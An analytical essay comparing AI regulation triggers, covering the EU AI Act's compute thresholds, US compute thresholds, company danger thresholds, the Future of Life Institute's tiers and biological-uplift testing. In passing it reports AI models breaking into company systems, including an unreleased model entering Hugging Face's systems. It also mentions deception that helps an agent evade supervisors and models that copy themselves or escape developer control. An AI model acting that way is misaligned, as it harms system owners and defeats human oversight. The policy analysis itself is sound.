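In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop discussing an AI doomsday because AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to the editorial, describes how critics wanted to push the question of existential risk aside or into the distant future.

Some of these critics argue that talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and distracts from existing harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) counters that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and that more investment need not distract from present harms. It adds that companies often discuss immediate harms, since these can damage their brands.

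A better argument for putting present dangers first is that the arrival of AGI is a poor signal for when to act. This argument does not depend on anyone being distracted. Officials who wait for AGI may never agree that it has arrived, and in the meantime they would have no reason to examine a narrow biological design tool. They also would not have foreseen the rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026, when criminals used cheap models that were much less capable than the best ones.

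Brookings gives another reason to put present harms first, which is that general AI is still remote. Its July 2025 article found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research, even at the level of a technician. OpenAI's automated research intern has since made that judgement out of date. Present harms may still deserve priority, but the claim that advanced AI is remote is now a weak reason to prioritise them.

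Which danger seems most urgent also depends on who is asked. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately reflects the risks to poorer countries. Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before large language models. About 79% of the experts in the Delphi study came from Europe or North America, so their ranking may also reflect those risks poorly.

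People who put AGI first can reply that some mistakes are permanent. A society can learn from a biased hiring program and replace it, but Grey and Segerie point out that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe. People would therefore have to work out how to control very capable agents before those agents existed. This is a good reason to start research early, but it doesn't justify waiting for AGI before dealing with a dangerous system that is already available.

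### Dangers that appear only in combination

The best argument for tracking the breadth of an AI model's abilities is that testing each skill separately can miss their combined effect. Suppose an attack has three steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each one, so the chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If an AI model raises the chance at each step to 30%, the chance of completing all three rises to 2.7%.

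A tester who studies one step and assumes the others stay the same will calculate that the overall chance rises to 0.3%. Three testers who each study a different step will all reach that figure, and each may consider the risk tolerable. With help at all three steps, however, the chance is 2.7%, 27 times the original.

Some abilities are especially important in combination. Grey and Segerie describe deception as a skill that amplifies other dangerous ones. It could help an attacker buy restricted materials or help an agent avoid its supervisors. The Claude break-ins also had more than one cause. A hacking test could have shown that the models could enter a company's systems, but not that they would discount evidence that the systems were real.

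People who watch single domains can reply that they should test whole tasks as well as separate skills, as UK AISI and CAISI already do with their simulated network attack. A similar test for biology could follow a novice from the first question to the finished laboratory work. If the model's help with several steps adds up to a serious danger, this test should reveal it without measuring how broad the model's abilities are.

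The difficulty is choosing which tasks to test. Ten skills can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and testers are unlikely to think of every harmful use of each combination. A measure of breadth can help, because a model that is competent in more fields has more combinations to check, but it can't show which combinations are dangerous.

Testing a model alone isn't enough either, because people can connect it to specialised tools, such as protein-design programs, after its release. Testers would have to give the model those tools and see what it could do with them.

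## Rules triggered by breadth and rules triggered by dangerous skills

Nobody can test every model with every tool people might connect to it, so lawmakers and companies need a way to decide which models deserve attention. They use a trigger, a condition that brings a model under the rules. Lawmakers, companies and campaigners have based triggers on breadth, the computing power used in training, skill in a dangerous field, and a combination of properties, each of which reflects a view about what predicts impact.

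### Breadth in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rules therefore cover even a narrow program if employers use it to screen job applications, and they cover a language model before anyone has chosen a use for it, because of what it can do.

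The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) objects that "significant generality" remains undefined, which leaves companies unsure whether the rules apply to them.

The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, thinks it would be impossible to list every task such a model must be able to do, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a test that companies can easily check. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, a computer's basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

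For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The type of output matters because, in the Commission's view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason more than any other kind of output does.

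| The Commission's example | Training compute | Passes both parts of the test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a broad range of text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Text model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription model | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Chess or weather model | 10²⁴ | No | No |

A model's actual breadth overrides the test, as in the case of the transcription model. This makes the rule fairer, but companies with unusual models still have to interpret the undefined phrase.

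A model that designs proteins or viruses would normally fail the test, because it outputs biological sequences. Someone could still argue that it does enough distinct tasks, as Bengio and colleagues do for AlphaFold 3. But the law also exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

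Under the EU AI Act, companies with general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires a company to check whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that in 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might have been. The Act requires companies to test only a smaller group of models for large-scale dangers.

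### The EU test for systemic risk

That smaller group consists of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to the group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. It can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but not that safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

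Companies must then test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Act's list of possible risks, which includes help with weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. The list also includes autonomy and access to tools as factors that affect risk. The EU therefore uses general ability to choose which models to examine and then requires companies to look for specific dangers.

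The threshold is meant to move as the best models improve. This makes sense if new dangers appear first in the newest models, but some dangers don't depend on how a model ranks against others. A model that can help a novice make a known pathogen will be just as dangerous in 2030, when it may be far behind the leading models.

The Act's systemic-risk category excludes narrow models. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of general-purpose models, and the Commission can add only those models to the category. It could add a broad model trained with little compute, but not a specialised virus-design tool.

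The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in late 2024 why the Commission might need to add models trained with less compute than the EU threshold. Its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet V3 came close to the leading models of the time on many tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that lowering the threshold would reflect DeepSeek's achievement, whereas raising it would fit the EU's wish to reduce regulation.

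Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

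Both complaints can be right, because a fixed threshold can cover more models every year while missing some that are as capable as those it originally covered. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP one year would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later and would fall below the threshold the year after that. Meanwhile, companies with larger budgets would train more and more models above it.

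### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the definition of a general-purpose model or the 10²⁵ figure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the changes give companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems but don't delay those for general-purpose models. The rules based on breadth therefore apply before many of the rules based on use, which are more likely to cover narrow systems.

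The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order companies to reduce risks. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. In September, Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman who said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

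Unreleased models are harder to regulate. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, notes that the definition excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. An OpenAI model that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was still in internal testing. A company could also use an unreleased model to automate its own AI research.

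The European Commission narrows this gap because it considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, so a company planning a release may have duties before training ends. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others. The courts may have to decide whether that covers a model that only helps to build the next model.

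Small modifications can also escape the rules. According to the FAQ, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's responsibility for it only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a dangerous skill may take far less, since researchers have partly restored the knowledge of human viruses that one model's designers had left out.

### Compute thresholds in the United States

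President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

The executive order set a lower compute threshold for biological models because a specialized model can become very good at its subject with much less compute than a general one. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the biological threshold but only a hundredth of the general one. Even the lower threshold would have missed the 2020 version of AlphaFold, which took far less than 10²³. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

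The EU uses a threshold of 10²³ training operations, together with language output, to help identify broad models. The US executive order applied the same threshold to models trained on biological data, which helped the government identify narrow but potentially dangerous ones.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not the biological one. The count includes later training as well as the original run. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks. Those risks include models giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading their developers' control. These developers must also assess the risks of using models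 internally.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Illinois's law goes further by including development in its trigger, according to 虎嗅网, but the main disclosure duties in these state laws still begin when a company deploys a model.

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a company can estimate its compute use before training begins, and no one has to agree on what intelligence is. But compute is a rough guide to ability. In Kearns's study of openly available models, size explained less than half of the variation in general ability. Training compute also doesn't reflect how long a model reasons when it answers, and developers can train a small model on a stronger one's outputs for a fraction of the original cost.

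A general compute threshold should work better for hacking than for biological design, because hacking skill largely follows programming and reasoning ability. Training a very large language model will probably make it better at hacking even if the company doesn't intend it, but won't necessarily make it better at designing viruses than a small specialized model.

### Thresholds for dangerous skills

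The leading AI companies' policies focus more directly on what a model could help someone do. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents from time to time. The thresholds in the table come from the 2025 versions, except Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which it was using in 2026.

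| Company | Biology | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon | No formal threshold | Doubles the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Equals giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant |
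| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or can replace a whole team of AI researchers |

One skill is enough to trigger these rules. A model that reached OpenAI's High level in biology would need safeguards before release even if it were mediocre at everything else. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A model would reach Critical in biology if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without human involvement.

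Sandbrink's distinction between widening access and raising the ceiling of harm helps explain why there are two levels. A language model that explains known methods is more likely to reach the novice level, whereas a design tool might reach the expert level without helping novices. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise had a higher threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes.

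The AI research thresholds concern a narrow activity but are meant to detect a broad effect. They are also the hardest to check, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

### Testing the biology threshold

For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against one of these thresholds in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Graders then scored the plans.

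The internet group averaged about 25%, and the Opus 4 group about 63%. The usual measure is:

uplift = average score with the model / average score without it

The improvement was 2.53-fold. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

The ratio depends heavily on how well people do without the model. If the internet group had scored 50%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of only 1.26 times. With a starting score of 25%, even a perfect score with the model would be only a fourfold uplift. A fixed ratio is therefore a poor threshold unless everyone uses the same test and similar participants.

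Writing a good plan also doesn't show that someone can make a weapon, and the later laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from language models. Anthropic's precaution was still reasonable, because a written test takes days and a laboratory trial takes months. A company that waited for the better evidence before taking precautions might by then have released the model, and perhaps its successor.

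### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Aguirre co-founded, has proposed rules based on three properties of AI systems: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), officials would count how many of these a system has to a high degree, because the institute expects control to become harder as they combine. A system counts as highly intelligent if it performs at expert level on its best tasks or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

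| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three is strong | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One is strong | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Two are strong | Registration | Approval of a numerical estimate showing that the risk of major harm is low enough |
| 3 | All three are strong | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can control it |
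| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement | Prohibited until an international agreement |

Tier 1 includes AlphaFold, which is strong only in intelligence, and GPT-3, which is strong only in generality. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced in December 2024, is in Tier 2. The institute lists trading bots as strongly autonomous, so the selling program in the flash crash would have needed an audit.

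Counting properties gives each one equal weight and ignores what a system is good at. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play different games, is both general and intelligent by the institute's definitions, so it would be in Tier 2 and need a numerical estimate of the risk of major harm. A program expert only at designing viruses would be in Tier 1. This ranking is reasonable for predicting loss of control but looks wrong for predicting misuse.

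The requirement for mathematical proof is also hard to meet, because nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will always accept being switched off. The institute replies that companies may not have to deploy such networks directly, because AI could write both ordinary programs that people can verify and the proofs. Until that works for systems with very broad abilities, Tier 3 would in practice be close to a ban.

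### Three systems under each trigger

The practical differences are easiest to see with three invented systems:

- A biological model trained on DNA with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. It designs viruses as well as an expert could, but can't use language or act by itself.
- A chatbot trained on text with 10²⁴ FLOP. It discusses almost any subject but makes frequent mistakes and can't use tools.
- A frontier agent trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It performs at an expert level in many fields, including hacking, and can work alone for hours.

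| Trigger | Biological model | Weak chatbot | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| EU: systemic risk | No | No | Yes |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company thresholds for dangerous skills | Perhaps, if its developer tests for help to experts | No | Very probably |
| Future of Life Institute | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |

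Every trigger covers the agent, so for systems like this the choice of trigger affects which obligations a company has more than whether it has any. If the agent had used four times as much training compute, it would fall into the institute's Tier 4, which prohibits it regardless of its skills.

The chatbot is the least dangerous of the three, yet it receives more attention under the current EU rules than the biological model does. The institute would put both in the same tier, although an auditor might then discover how different their dangers are. Only one government trigger in the table clearly covers the biological model. That trigger is no longer in force, and it would have missed the model if training had taken 10²² FLOP.

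Company thresholds could detect the right danger in the biological model, but only its developer's policy would apply, and a university laboratory or small biotechnology company may not have one. A developer with a policy might still miss the danger if it tested only whether the model helped novices. The result could change if someone connected the biological model to the agent, which could then operate it for people who lacked the expertise.

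### The cost of testing and the gap for specialised models

If dangerous skills matter most, the alternative is to test every model for them, but this would take a lot of expert time. If each of the 201 models that Epoch AI counted needed one month of an expert's time in each of biology, hacking and AI research, the tests would take 603 months of work. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It would need nearly 17 months to finish, by which time many of the models would be obsolete. If a compute threshold reduced the list to 30 models, the unit could finish the same tests in two and a half months.

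The EU makes companies do most of the testing so that officials can concentrate on checking it. Even that may require more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Google DeepMind reduces the work by using early-warning tests to decide when a model needs closer study. These tests work only if they rarely miss a dangerous model, because a model they miss never gets the closer study.

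Companies also have a conflict of interest because they write their own thresholds and profit from releasing models. California's law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish their policies, follow them and explain important changes, but it doesn't set the thresholds.

Regulators have a reason to leave most specialised models alone, because nearly all are harmless and many are useful to science. The Future of Life Institute similarly defends its tiers as a way to avoid burdening relatively low-risk and narrow systems. This is a good argument against testing every narrow model, but a much weaker one against testing the ones in a few dangerous fields.

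Such testing would probably be manageable, since the survey of biological tools found only about 13 with high potential for misuse. A regulator could review that many every year without measuring any model's generality or compute.

Such a list would come too late to control the release of tools that are already fully open source. For these, governments would have to rely on later obstacles, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which apply whether a customer's design came from a specialised tool, a general-purpose model or a textbook.
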